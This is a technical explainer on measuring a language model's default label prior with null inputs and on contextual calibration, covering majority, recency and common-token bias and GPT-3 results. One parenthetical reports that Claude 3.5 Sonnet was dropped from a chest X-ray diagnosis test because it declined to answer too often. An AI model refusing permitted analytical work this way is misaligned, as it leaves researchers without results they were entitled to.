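# Estimating a language model's default prior from content-free and empty inputs

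## Label probabilities, null inputs and three meanings of "prior"

The default prior of a language model is its tendency to favour some answers before it has received anything relevant to the question. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative may favour "Positive" even when the review field contains only "N/A". Researchers measure this tendency mostly to subtract it from the model's answers, and sometimes to learn what the model produces when nobody steers it. They use at least three different quantities to measure it, and call all three the model's prior.

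### From next-token probabilities to a label

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. To write text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this loop with a program that always picks the most probable token. The common alternative is sampling, which picks a token at random in proportion to its probability.

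None of this is a classifier yet. To get one, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, write a prompt like this one:

```
Input: Subpar acting.    Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film.   Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing.          Sentiment:
```

The repeated frame of "Input" and "Sentiment" is the template. The first two lines are demonstrations, which are solved examples placed before the case to be answered. "Amazing." is the test input, and everything else in the prompt is the context, written C in formulas. "Negative" and "Positive" are the label names, the words that stand for the two classes.

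After the last "Sentiment:" the model still spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, including "Great", "Mixed" and a line break. The researcher looks up the probabilities of the label names only and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "Positive" gets 0.12, "Negative" gets 0.04 and the other tokens share the remaining 0.84. Rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25. In symbols, with lower-case p for the raw next-token probability:

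$$P(y \mid x, C) = \frac{p(y \mid x, C)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, C)}$$

where x is the test input, y is a label name and the sum runs over all the label names. The step discards the 0.84, and with it any sign that the model was about to write something other than a label.

It does not change the ratio between the labels, which is one reason to work with log-odds, the logarithm of that ratio. Here the log-odds of "Positive" against "Negative" are log(0.12/0.04) = log 3, about 1.1. Zero means no preference, and a negative value means a preference for "Negative". *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) notes that the log-odds exactly equal the difference between the two logits. This is because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same number. For answers longer than one token, *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026) adds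 up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens and compares the sums.

### Base models, assistants and the start token

It matters which model receives the prompt. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test language models on reasoning, reserves the term "base" for models that have only been pre-trained to predict the next token of a large body of text. Post-training then turns a base model into an assistant, typically by training it on pairs of instructions and target responses, and then on preferences between responses.

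Developers can train several models from one base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes OLMo 3 7B, whose base has three such descendants: a "Think" version for explicit reasoning, an "Instruct" version for conversation, and a third trained by reinforcement learning without any supervised stage. The phrase "OLMo 3's prior" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version.

Assistants and base models also take their prompts differently. Developers train assistants on a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the replies. A base model has no such template, as *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) points out, so a researcher gives it plain text to continue. Even an empty user message reaches an assistant wrapped in markers, which indicate that a conversation has begun and a reply is due. A base model needs at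 least one token to compute anything, so the closest it can get to an empty prompt is the start token, a special token that marks the beginning of a text.

### Three quantities under one name

A null input is any input meant to carry no information about the right answer: "N/A", an empty string, a handful of random words. If it is a fixed string such as "N/A", it is a placeholder. Put a null input where "Amazing." stood, keep the context as it was, and look up the label probabilities. The result is the null reading,

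$$P(y \mid x_0, C)$$

with $x_0$ for the null input. Zhao and colleagues introduced the "N/A" version in order to correct the model's answers by it.

The batch mean uses real inputs. Take M reviews whose labels nobody knows, run each through the same context, and average:

$$\bar{P}(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(y \mid x_i, C)$$

In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) offer this in place of the null reading, as a better estimate of the label probabilities given the context alone.

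Then there is the distribution over whole texts. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all strings that open with the start token and close with an end token. The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid \text{start}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

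Unconditional sampling, in which the model generates text from the start token alone, draws from this distribution. It uses no template or label names, and it produces a text, whereas the null reading and the batch mean give a few probabilities.

These quantities can differ. The null reading is the model's output on one unusual input, while the batch mean is its average output over ordinary inputs, so the two match only if the unusual input happens to produce the average output. The batch mean also depends on the mix of inputs. If 80% of the reviews in a batch are positive, a flawless classifier will have a mean of 0.8 for "Positive" even though it has no bias. The text distribution can differ from the label probabilities too. A base model might hardly ever write a favourable film review from the start token and still give "Positive" the higher probability after "Sentiment:", because the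 template and the demonstrations change the probabilities.

A hybrid exists as well. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) has the model write its own reviews after the demonstrations and then averages the label probabilities over those. The target is

$$P(y \mid C) = \sum_x P(x \mid C)\, P(y \mid x, C)$$

a sum over every possible input, each weighted by how probable the model makes it in that context. If one insists on the textbook meaning of a prior (the probability of a label under the model's own distribution, before conditioning on the input), this sum is the label prior. It is impossible to compute in full, hence the sampling.

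### What a null reading measures

The relation between a null reading and the label prior is a short piece of algebra. Hold the context fixed. The model supplies P(x | C), the probability of an input following the context, and P(y | x, C), the probability of a label following that input. Their product is a joint distribution over inputs and labels, so Bayes' rule applies:

$$P(y \mid x, C) = \frac{P(y \mid C)\, P(x \mid y, C)}{P(x \mid C)}$$

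Write this down for two labels, $y_1$ and $y_2$, with the null input $x_0$ in place of x, and divide one line by the other. The denominator cancels. Taking logarithms leaves

$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \mid x_0, C)}{P(y_2 \mid x_0, C)} = \log\frac{P(y_1 \mid C)}{P(y_2 \mid C)} + \log\frac{P(x_0 \mid y_1, C)}{P(x_0 \mid y_2, C)}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the null reading, which a researcher can observe. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which the researcher wants to estimate. The last term is the log likelihood ratio of the null input, which measures how much more probable that input is under one label than under the other.

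An example with invented numbers shows how the last term can distort the null reading. If the prior odds are even and "N/A" is three times as probable under "Negative" as under "Positive", the null reading gives "Positive" a probability of only 0.25. A researcher who takes this at face value will report a negative lean that does not exist. If the prior odds are instead three to one in favour of "Positive", the two terms cancel, the null reading is 0.5, and the researcher will miss a real lean. The null reading is a single observation, so it cannot determine both terms.

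So a null input is content-free exactly when $P(x_0 \mid y, C)$ is the same for every label y. This is stricter than looking meaningless to a person. The string's rarity doesn't matter, since "N/A" could be a one-in-a-million review under both labels and still qualify. The condition also depends on the context and the label names. A string that is neutral between "Positive" and "Negative" need not be neutral between "True" and "False". *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* objects that nobody had verified the condition for strings like "N/A", and adds that such strings hardly occur as inputs in pre-training text. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) use random words from the task's own texts and claim only that these null inputs are nearly content-free.

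Could one check? Not from the null reading alone. The label comes after the input in the prompt, so the model never outputs $P(x_0 \mid y, C)$ directly; one has to work it out from the joint distribution, and doing so turns the condition into $P(y \mid x_0, C) = P(y \mid C)$. In words, the null input is content-free if its reading equals the prior. Certifying a null input therefore takes a separate estimate of the prior, which means averaging over inputs after all. (Once somebody has done that for a given context, the null input is mostly useful as a cheap stand-in.)

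Averaging over inputs also requires choosing a distribution of inputs. The algebra above holds for any distribution that gives the null input nonzero probability. If the inputs are those the model itself would write, the prior is the sum in *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning*. If they are the reviews that actually arrive, the prior is the quantity that the batch mean estimates. The same string can be content-free relative to one of these distributions and informative relative to the other.

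### One offset for every input

Suppose the estimate of the prior is right. The usual corrections then all subtract a reference value from the log-odds:

$$\text{corrected log-odds}(x) = \text{log-odds}(x) - b$$

The value b is an offset that is the same for every test input. It may come from a null reading or from real inputs. Zhao and colleagues divide each label's probability by its null reading, which is equivalent to subtracting b from the log-odds. If b is 1.1, a review with log-odds of 0.4 drops to −0.7 and changes from "Positive" to "Negative", while a review at 2.5 drops to 1.4 and keeps its label. Some variants subtract from the probabilities themselves. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) expresses all of these methods as multiplying each label's probability by one constant and adding another. Only the multiplication is exactly a constant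 shift in log-odds, though with two labels either operation only moves a single threshold.

With more than two labels, each label gets its own offset. Yan and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, of which "true" is correct. They calculate the offsets by balancing the answer frequencies over a set of unlabelled examples, without a null input, but the arithmetic is the same. Before the correction, "unknown" has the highest score, −3.49, against −5.89 for "true" and −6.18 for "false". The offsets add 3.25 to "true", 1.55 to "false" and nothing to "unknown". After the correction, "true" has the highest score, −2.64, and "false" has −4.63.

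The same three offsets apply to every other question in the task. All these methods therefore assume that the bias is the same shift for every input, in addition to assuming that the reference value is accurate.

When would that be so? Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, split the gap between the true log-odds and the model's log-odds into two terms. With P* for the true probabilities, the gap for label 1 against label 0 is

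$$\log\frac{P^*(1)\,P(0 \mid C)}{P^*(0)\,P(1 \mid C)} + \log\frac{P^*(x \mid 1)\,P(x \mid 0, C)}{P^*(x \mid 0)\,P(x \mid 1, C)}$$

The first term does not contain x. It compares how common the labels are with how common the model makes them, and a single offset can cancel it. The second term contains x, so a single offset can cancel it only if its value is the same for every input. In the simplest case that value is zero, and the model's probabilities match what positive and negative reviews look like but are wrong about how many of each there are, which statisticians call label shift. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) finds a similar condition for steering a model's writing by adding one fixed set of numbers to its logits. This method is exactly right only if the ideal correction is the sum of a part that depends only on the token and a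 part that depends only on the text so far, because the second part shifts all the logits equally and so doesn't change the probabilities.

The assumption can fail even when the average lean looks normal. For example, a model might lean towards "Positive" on long reviews and equally towards "Negative" on short ones. Its average lean is then zero, so the offset corrects none of the errors. Gundem and colleagues also stress that an offset moves the decision threshold but cannot reverse which side of it gets which label. If a model systematically scores bad reviews as more positive than good ones, no value of b will help. Yan and colleagues see this limitation as an advantage. A global offset cannot change how inputs rank for a given label, so it cannot teach the model the task, and any improvement must come from distinctions already in the scores.

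The target distribution for the shift is a separate choice. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that contextual calibration, the method of Zhao and colleagues, assumes the label probabilities for a content-free input should ideally be uniform. The general formula in *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* multiplies each label's probability by the ratio of its true frequency to the model's prior. Uniform frequencies are a convention used when the true ones are unknown. If 80% of the reviews are positive, the correction should remove the model's prior and then add log 4, about 1.4, to the log-odds of "Positive".

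### Two senses of "calibration"

In the names of these methods, "calibration" means zeroing an instrument. Zhao and colleagues compare the model to a weighing scale that shows a value with nothing on it. In most of machine learning, the word means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) gives the standard definition, under which a model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns probability p, a share p turn out to be true. When such a model assigns patients a 70% chance of having a disease, about 70% of them have it. Zhao and colleagues separate the two senses in a footnote. Other papers mix them. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022), for example, defines calibration by confidence and accuracy, then applies contextual calibration to improve it.

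A model can pass either test and fail the other. A model that splits "N/A" evenly between two labels may still assign 99% probability to its answer on every real input and be right only 70% of the time. Conversely, suppose 80% of a clinic's patients are ill, and a model's stated probabilities match the outcomes but its null reading for "ill" is 0.8. Shifting the null reading to 0.5 subtracts log 4 from every patient's log-odds. Patients whom the model had correctly put at 80% now come out at 50%, so its probabilities no longer match the outcomes.

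## Label biases and how null inputs separate them

A model can favor "Positive" for several unrelated reasons. Most of the demonstrations may be positive, or only the last one, or "Positive" may be a more common word than "Negative". A single null-input measurement combines these effects. Separating them is useful because new demonstrations can correct a bias that comes from the demonstrations, but not one that comes from the word.

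### Three biases in GPT-3

The standard evidence comes from a 2021 study of GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model. Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version four demonstrations from SST-2, a balanced set of film reviews, and found that changing only their order could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. They traced this instability to three biases.

Majority label bias is a tendency to repeat answers that are frequent in the prompt. When most of the demonstrations were positive, GPT-3 heavily favoured "Positive". The bias also appears when answers are open-ended. On LAMA, a collection of fact-retrieval prompts such as "Obama was born in", 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four demonstration answers, while the correct rate of repetition was 24.7%. When there is only one demonstration, its class is the majority, and the model often repeated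 it. Zhao and colleagues use this to explain why one demonstration can be worse than none. On DBPedia, which has 14 topic classes, adding a single demonstration lowered mean accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%.

Recency bias is the tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. Two positive reviews followed by two negative ones made the model strongly prefer "Negative". After three positive reviews and one negative, it predicted "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, so the last label outweighed the majority label in that prompt. On LAMA, the model repeated the answers of the first to fourth demonstrations 8.5, 8.3, 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points more often than a repeat would have been correct. Without this correction, the third demonstration would appear to have a stronger effect than the fourth, because its raw repeat rate was higher (29.9% versus 26.8%).

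Common token bias is a preference for words that were frequent in the pre-training text. On DBPedia, whose classes are equally common, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Without demonstrations, the correlation between a label name's frequency on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67. This evidence is decent but not overwhelming, because there are only 14 classes and that correlation leaves more than half of the variance unexplained.

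All of this evidence came from real inputs. Zhao and colleagues counted the model's predictions on them, and only afterwards used the null input "N/A" to correct those predictions. They didn't need to separate the causes, because the combined effect was typically a simple shift. For one SST-2 prompt, raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy, regardless of which biases caused the shift.

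*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) proposes a mechanism for the majority effect based on attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to a language model's next prediction. It argues that the label positions in the prompt compete for this weight, so a label that occurs more often collects a larger total. In a test with the made-up labels "foo" and "bar", removing a "foo" demonstration raised the attention on the "bar" positions.

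### Sorting biases by where they come from

Fei and colleagues assign a bias to each of the three components of a prediction: the label name, the context and the test input.

Vanilla-label bias is the model's preference for a label name regardless of context. Common token bias is one possible cause. Context-label bias covers all bias from the prompt, including majority bias, recency bias and the effect of the template. Domain-label bias comes from the kind of text the task uses. For example, a model might have to label patients "sick" or "healthy" from medical descriptions. In ordinary writing, medical vocabulary mostly accompanies people with health problems, so the vocabulary alone can push the model towards "sick", even without any information about the particular patient.

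Other papers classify these biases slightly differently. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) calls majority and recency bias "contextual" and the preference for frequent words "model-intrinsic". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* adds a bias related to the length of the label name, which would presumably count as vanilla-label bias.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) draws a similar distinction through experiments with open-ended questions. It calls a bias deep if the model's favourite answer survives a rewording of the question, and shallow if it doesn't. Asked for a random popular butterfly, a model keeps choosing the monarch. Asked for a random number, it picks 42, but it picks 3 when the question is framed differently. In Olmo-3-7B, most of the deep bias was already present after pre-training, while shallow bias kept growing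 through every later stage of training. If label names behave the same way, which would need to be checked, vanilla-label bias would come mostly from the base model.

### Separating the biases by subtraction

Fei and colleagues' definitions suggest measuring each bias by changing one factor, holding the rest fixed, and subtracting one null reading from the other. They made this comparison only for domain-label bias, where random words from a hate-speech dataset pushed a model towards "hate" and random English words did not.

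Here is the full design for film reviews, with invented numbers. P and N stand for positive and negative demonstrations, listed in order of appearance. General words are random English words, and task words are random words from the reviews.

| Demonstrations | Null input | Probability of "Positive" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | general words | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| N N P P | general words | 0.77 | 1.2 |
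| P P N N | general words | 0.40 | −0.4 |
| N P P P | general words | 0.83 | 1.6 |
| P N P P | general words | 0.83 | 1.6 |
| P P N P | general words | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| P P P N | general words | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| P P N N | task words | 0.25 | −1.1 |

With no demonstrations, the log-odds are 0.4, which estimates vanilla-label bias. The two balanced prompts contain the same four reviews in a different order, so comparing them shows the effect of recency. Moving the positive reviews to the end raises the log-odds by 1.6, from −0.4 to 1.2.

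To measure the majority effect, we average over orders so that recency doesn't affect the result. The log-odds average 0.4 for the two balanced prompts and 1.2 for the four prompts with three positive reviews, so the majority effect is 0.8. To measure domain-label bias, we keep the prompt P P N N and replace the general words with task words. The log-odds drop from −0.4 to −1.1, a shift of 0.7 towards "Negative".

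The prompt P P P N has a null reading of 0.60, the same as with no demonstrations, because two biases cancel. The majority label shifts the prediction towards "Positive", and the last label shifts it back towards "Negative". A researcher who took only this reading would wrongly conclude that the demonstrations had no effect.

Subtraction can also remove some of the error from a null input that is not truly content-free. If the general words themselves make "Positive" slightly more likely, they distort the estimate of vanilla-label bias. This error cancels when two orders are compared, provided that the words have the same effect in both contexts.

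The prior cancels in the comparison between general and task words because the context is the same, leaving the difference between two likelihood ratios. Domain-label bias, measured this way, is therefore evidence that the model reads into the vocabulary, not part of the prior in the textbook sense. That evidence would be legitimate if the words really were more common in one class, but it is worthless if they are equally common in both classes of the dataset.

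Even without demonstrations, the prompt contains the template, so the vanilla estimate includes the template's effect unless the researcher averages over several templates. Reordering the demonstrations changes the last review as well as the last label, so the comparison needs several sets of reviews. The biases also may not be additive, which the researcher can check by repeating the comparison of general and task words without demonstrations. If the shift is no longer about −0.7, the domain and context effects interact, and a separate number for each is misleading.

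### Measuring bias on real inputs

In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) measured label bias in two ways, both without null inputs. They tested ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

The bias score compares the model's average output with a uniform one. Take 32 labelled examples, average the model's label probabilities within each true class, and then average those class averages to get $\hat{p}(y)$. With |Y| labels,

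$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|\hat{p}(y) - \frac{1}{|Y|}\right|$$

This resembles the batch mean, but averaging by class first keeps an excess of positive reviews from being mistaken for a bias towards "Positive". The method requires labelled examples.

The other measure is the relative standard deviation of class accuracy, or RSD. With $acc_i$ for the accuracy on class i and $acc$ for the overall accuracy,

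$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{acc}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i}(acc_i - acc)^2}$$

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every question, and the correct answer to half of the questions is "no". Its bias score is only 0.05, but it gets every "yes" question right and every "no" question wrong, so its RSD is 1. A null reading of 0.55 would make the bias look just as small as the bias score does.

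*Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given labelled examples, correctly identified 112 of 114 students with a "sensing" learning style but none of the 39 with an "intuitive" one. The formula above gives an RSD of about 0.75, though the overall accuracy of 73% looks respectable. A null reading might have revealed a lean towards "sensing", but not that the lean was large enough, relative to the evidence in the dialogues, to keep the model from correctly identifying any "intuitive" students.

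Null readings also cannot be used to check a correction built from them, because the correction makes those readings even across labels whether or not the answers to real questions improve. Reif and Schwartz raise this objection to the measure in Fei and colleagues' paper, which uses the same random task words to calculate the bias and to correct it.

Their results show a lot of bias. With no demonstrations or only two, every model had an RSD of at least 0.6, and the base models were around 0.9. Eight demonstrations reduced the RSD to about 0.4, and adding more hardly helped. Training models to follow instructions lowered the RSD but often raised the bias score, which suggests these models get more classes right while becoming more confident in their preferred answers. The bias also persisted on 18 tasks with interchangeable labels such as A, B, C and D, so the meanings of the label names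 can't fully explain it.

RSD also has flaws. If one class is harder than the other, the accuracies will differ even in a model with no preference between the labels. And because overall accuracy is in the denominator, a weaker model gets a higher RSD for the same spread between classes. The correlation of −0.74 they report between performance and RSD across different sets of demonstrations is therefore less striking than it looks, since part of it comes from the formula.

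### Majority and recency bias in newer models

Majority label bias did not end with GPT-3. Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, showed GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet medical images with diagnoses attached, and varied the share of positive diagnoses. The share of positive predictions rose almost linearly with it. (They dropped Claude from the chest X-ray test because it declined to answer too often.)

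When malignant lesions were more common among the demonstrations for one range of skin tones, the models also predicted malignancy more often for new patients in that range, with gaps of up to 30 percentage points. No single null reading can detect this shift, because it depends on the patient's skin tone.

It is debatable whether all of this is bias. If the demonstrations are a random sample of the cases that a clinic sees, their label proportions are informative, and a good diagnostician would use them. Xu and colleagues advise matching the proportions in the prompt to those in the target population. The proportions become a problem when someone picks three positive examples and one negative for no particular reason.

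Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, found a lopsided version of the effect. They had Llama-3.1-8B accept or reject answers to questions about short videos, and changed only the demonstrations. In one dataset, human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted about 55% with balanced demonstrations and 86.0% with three acceptances to one rejection. With three rejections to one acceptance, it accepted 58.0%, almost the same as with balanced demonstrations. A second dataset showed the same pattern.

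Each imbalance had only one set of demonstrations, though, and the set with three acceptances also had a different mix of question types. A smaller test with single demonstrations supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to a pre-existing bias towards acceptance, which mostly-"No" demonstrations must first cancel. Their own figures fit this explanation poorly, because a model biased towards acceptance should accept more answers than the humans do when the demonstrations are balanced, and the model accepted slightly fewer. Measuring the model's response to null inputs after each set of demonstrations would test the explanation directly.

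Reif and Schwartz seem to contradict both papers. On 197 two-label tasks with eight demonstrations, they found that imbalance hardly mattered unless at least seven of the eight shared a label. But their measures ignore the direction of a bias, and at each level of imbalance they averaged over prompts favouring either label. Suppose a model leans towards "yes" by 0.10, and the demonstrations shift it by 0.05 towards the majority label. The bias scores are 0.15 when the majority is "yes" and 0.05 when it is "no", which average to 0.10, the same as with no shift. The average rises only if the shift is larger than the original lean. Their result is therefore compatible with a steady majority effect in every prompt.

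Recency bias is harder to measure in current models. Ahmad and colleagues kept the order of the demonstrations fixed, and Xu and colleagues randomised it, so neither experiment isolates the effect of the last label. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) comes closest. It had twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge items after a conversation of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts. Across all conditions, 15.3% of the usual verdicts differed from those in a fresh conversation, though this figure includes some sampling noise and also counts balanced conversations. In a follow-up, five skewed turns had the same effect wherever they stood in a 50-turn conversation, whereas a recency bias like GPT-3's would give later turns a larger effect. The comparison is loose because these turns were full exchanges rather than labelled demonstrations.

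*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that general sensitivity to position is pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost absent in models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode.

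## Contextual calibration with placeholder inputs

Contextual calibration uses placeholders to measure the combined effect of majority, recency and common token bias, without separating the three. It takes this measurement once per context and removes that amount from every answer. Zhao and colleagues introduced the method for GPT-3 in 2021, and it remains a common baseline. *RBCorr* (2026), for example, compares its correction for answer bias with contextual calibration.

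### From a null reading to a correction

The procedure needs no training and no labelled data beyond the demonstrations.

1. Keep the instructions, template and demonstrations exactly as they are, and put "N/A" where the test input would go.
2. Look up the label probabilities, which gives the null reading for "N/A".
3. Do the same with "[MASK]" and with an empty string, and average the three sets of probabilities. Call the average $p_{\text{null}}$.
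4. For each real test input, divide every label's probability by that label's value in $p_{\text{null}}$, and choose the label with the largest result.

Zhao and colleagues write the correction as an affine transformation, which is a multiplication followed by an addition:

$$q = \text{softmax}(Wp + b), \qquad W = \text{diag}(p_{\text{null}})^{-1}, \qquad b = 0$$

Here p is the list of label probabilities for the test input. The matrix W has 1/$p_{\text{null}}$ for each label on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying p by W performs the division in step 4. Such transformations were already common, but researchers fitted W and b on labelled data and usually applied them to the logits. Zhao and colleagues had no spare labelled data, and OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 returned only probabilities.

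In their example, the prompt contains the two reviews "Subpar acting." and "Beautiful film.", and GPT-3 gives "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being "Positive". Suppose GPT-3 gives a real review a 55% probability of being "Positive", and "N/A" is the only placeholder. Without a correction, the answer is "Positive". Dividing each label's probability for the review by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative".

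All this does is move the decision threshold. "Positive" wins if

$$\frac{p}{0.618} > \frac{1-p}{0.382}$$

which simplifies to p > 0.618. The threshold has moved from 0.5 to the null reading. A review at 60% also changes its label, while one at 65% keeps it. In log-odds, the offset is log(0.618/0.382), about 0.48, and the review at 55% drops from 0.20 to −0.28.

The softmax in the formula does not change which label scores highest, and Zhao and colleagues leave it out when they make predictions. However, it distorts the corrected probabilities. If the model is completely certain that a review is positive, the two ratios are 1.62 and 0, and the softmax turns them into 83% and 17%. Rescaling the ratios to add up to one avoids this.

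The offset is valid only for the context in which it was measured, because changing the demonstrations or their order can change the model's default preference among the labels. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) runs each prompt with the labels in natural and in reversed order, so it takes a separate "N/A" reading for each order.

### Subtraction for generated answers

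In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues mention an alternative that subtracts the null reading instead of dividing by it. In the formula, W becomes the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and b becomes $-p_{\text{null}}$. With two labels this makes no difference, because

$$p - 0.618 > (1-p) - 0.382$$

also simplifies to p > 0.618. The two versions can disagree only when there are three or more possible answers. Zhao and colleagues found that division worked better for classification and subtraction for generated answers.

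When the model generates an answer on LAMA, it chooses from about 50,000 tokens rather than a short list of labels, and any of them could follow a prompt such as "Khalid Karami was born in". The correction applies only to the first token of the answer, which nearly determined the rest on these tasks.

The footnote doesn't explain why subtraction works better than division here, but a plausible reason is that dividing by a tiny probability can inflate a score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Iran" has a probability of 0.20 after the real prompt and 0.02 after the null input, while an obscure token has 0.001 and 0.00001. Division gives "Iran" a score of 10 and the obscure token 100, whereas subtraction gives them 0.18 and about 0.001. Most tokens have a probability near zero after the null input, so division would give many irrelevant ones high scores.

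The null input can also follow the task's format. For LAMA, Zhao and colleagues replace only the subject, which gives "N/A was born in". The model then assigns high probabilities to places that often follow "was born in", regardless of the subject. Subtracting these probabilities counteracts GPT-3's tendency to output common entities like "America" when the right answer is rarer.

The script that Zhao and colleagues released for this task, *run_lama.py*, departs from the paper in two ways. It uses the word "BLANK" in place of the empty string, presumably because an empty subject would leave a sentence that starts with "was born in". It also takes the lowest of each token's probabilities after the three placeholder inputs, whereas the paper describes an average. Taking the lowest is more cautious, because it hardly penalises a country that is probable after "N/A was born in" but not after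 the other two. This is reasonable if the string "N/A" made the country probable. It is unclear which version produced the published figures because, according to the notes to the released code, *few shot learning*, Zhao and colleagues reorganised the code, and its demonstrations differ from those behind the published results.

### Results on GPT-3 and GPT-2

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3 with 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters and on GPT-2 with 1.5 billion. They used six classification datasets, LAMA, and four tasks that require extracting information from a sentence, such as the airline in a flight request. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and later papers have compared the method with newer corrections.

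Each prompt had 0, 1, 4 or 8 demonstrations. Every setting with demonstrations used five random sets, the same ones with and without the correction, and the reported accuracy is the mean over the five. Labels were not balanced within a set, so majority label bias could appear.

This is a selection of the GPT-3 results. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent before and after the correction.

| Dataset | Parameters | 0 demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 8 |
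|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (4 news topics) | 175B | 43.9 → 73.9 | 62.1 → 77.1 | 61.0 → 85.9 | 79.1 → 84.3 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 2.7B | 36.0 → 38.7 | 25.9 → 61.6 | 61.0 → 66.0 | 72.6 → 74.8 |
| DBPedia | 175B | 22.0 → 59.7 | 79.3 → 85.3 | 84.6 → 86.9 | 82.3 → 86.9 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2.7B | 57.2 → 71.4 | 67.3 → 79.1 | 59.1 → 79.9 | 54.0 → 82.0 |
| SST-2 | 175B | 71.6 → 75.8 | 93.3 → 94.7 | 93.6 → 94.3 | 95.6 → 95.3 |
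| RTE (does a statement follow from a text?) | 175B | 57.8 → 57.8 | 62.9 → 62.8 | 58.7 → 60.4 | 66.2 → 65.5 |
| LAMA (facts) | 175B | 23.5 → 30.1 | 48.9 → 49.0 | 62.0 → 61.8 | 63.8 → 63.6 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 30.0 percentage points matches its result on AGNews without demonstrations. Its table shows larger gains of 37.7 and 35.7 points on DBPedia. The 37.7-point gain comes from a single prompt, because there were no demonstrations to vary.

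On SST-2 with the smaller model, as the number of demonstrations rose from one to eight, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.0% without the correction but rose from 79.1% to 82.0% with it. The decline apparently came entirely from a badly placed threshold, not from any loss in the model's ability to tell good reviews from bad ones.

Calibration barely improved the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy on SST-2 once it had a demonstration, or on RTE. On SST-2, the model was already right about 95% of the time, so it had little room to improve. On RTE, which has two possible answers, it was right only about 60% of the time, but no threshold will separate the two classes if their scores overlap heavily.

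*In-Context Fixation* (2026) found the same limit in Pythia-1B, a small open base model, using prompts whose demonstrations all carry the same label. The model scored 0% on three tasks. Contextual calibration raised its score to 100% on arithmetic and 60% on categories, but left it at 0% on negation. The paper concludes that the arithmetic errors were purely label bias. That conclusion may be too strong, because if every test item belongs to the class missing from the demonstrations, as in the paper's test of cats after demonstrations labelled only "dog", moving the threshold far enough will produce a score of 100% even if the model cannot tell the classes apart.

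The correction also made accuracy less dependent on which demonstrations the prompt contained. On AGNews with four demonstrations, the standard deviation across the five sets fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points for the largest model. In some cases it rose instead. On TREC, which classifies questions by answer type, it went from 11.5 to 13.2 for the smallest GPT-3 with four demonstrations. In a separate experiment on SST-2, Zhao and colleagues kept the demonstrations fixed and tried 15 prompt formats, and the correction raised both the average and the worst accuracy.

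Zhao and colleagues say that accuracy drops on four datasets when the prompt goes from no demonstrations to one, and that the correction removes the drop on three of them, but their table doesn't fit this claim well. They count SST-2 among the four, but its mean accuracy rises in every row. For the smallest GPT-3, the classification datasets with a drop are AGNews, TREC, DBPedia and CB (a three-way version of the RTE task). The correction removes the drop only on DBPedia. The drop shrinks on AGNews (from 11.7 to 3.6 points) and TREC (from 6.7 to 2.0), and grows on CB (from 10.8 to 17.0).

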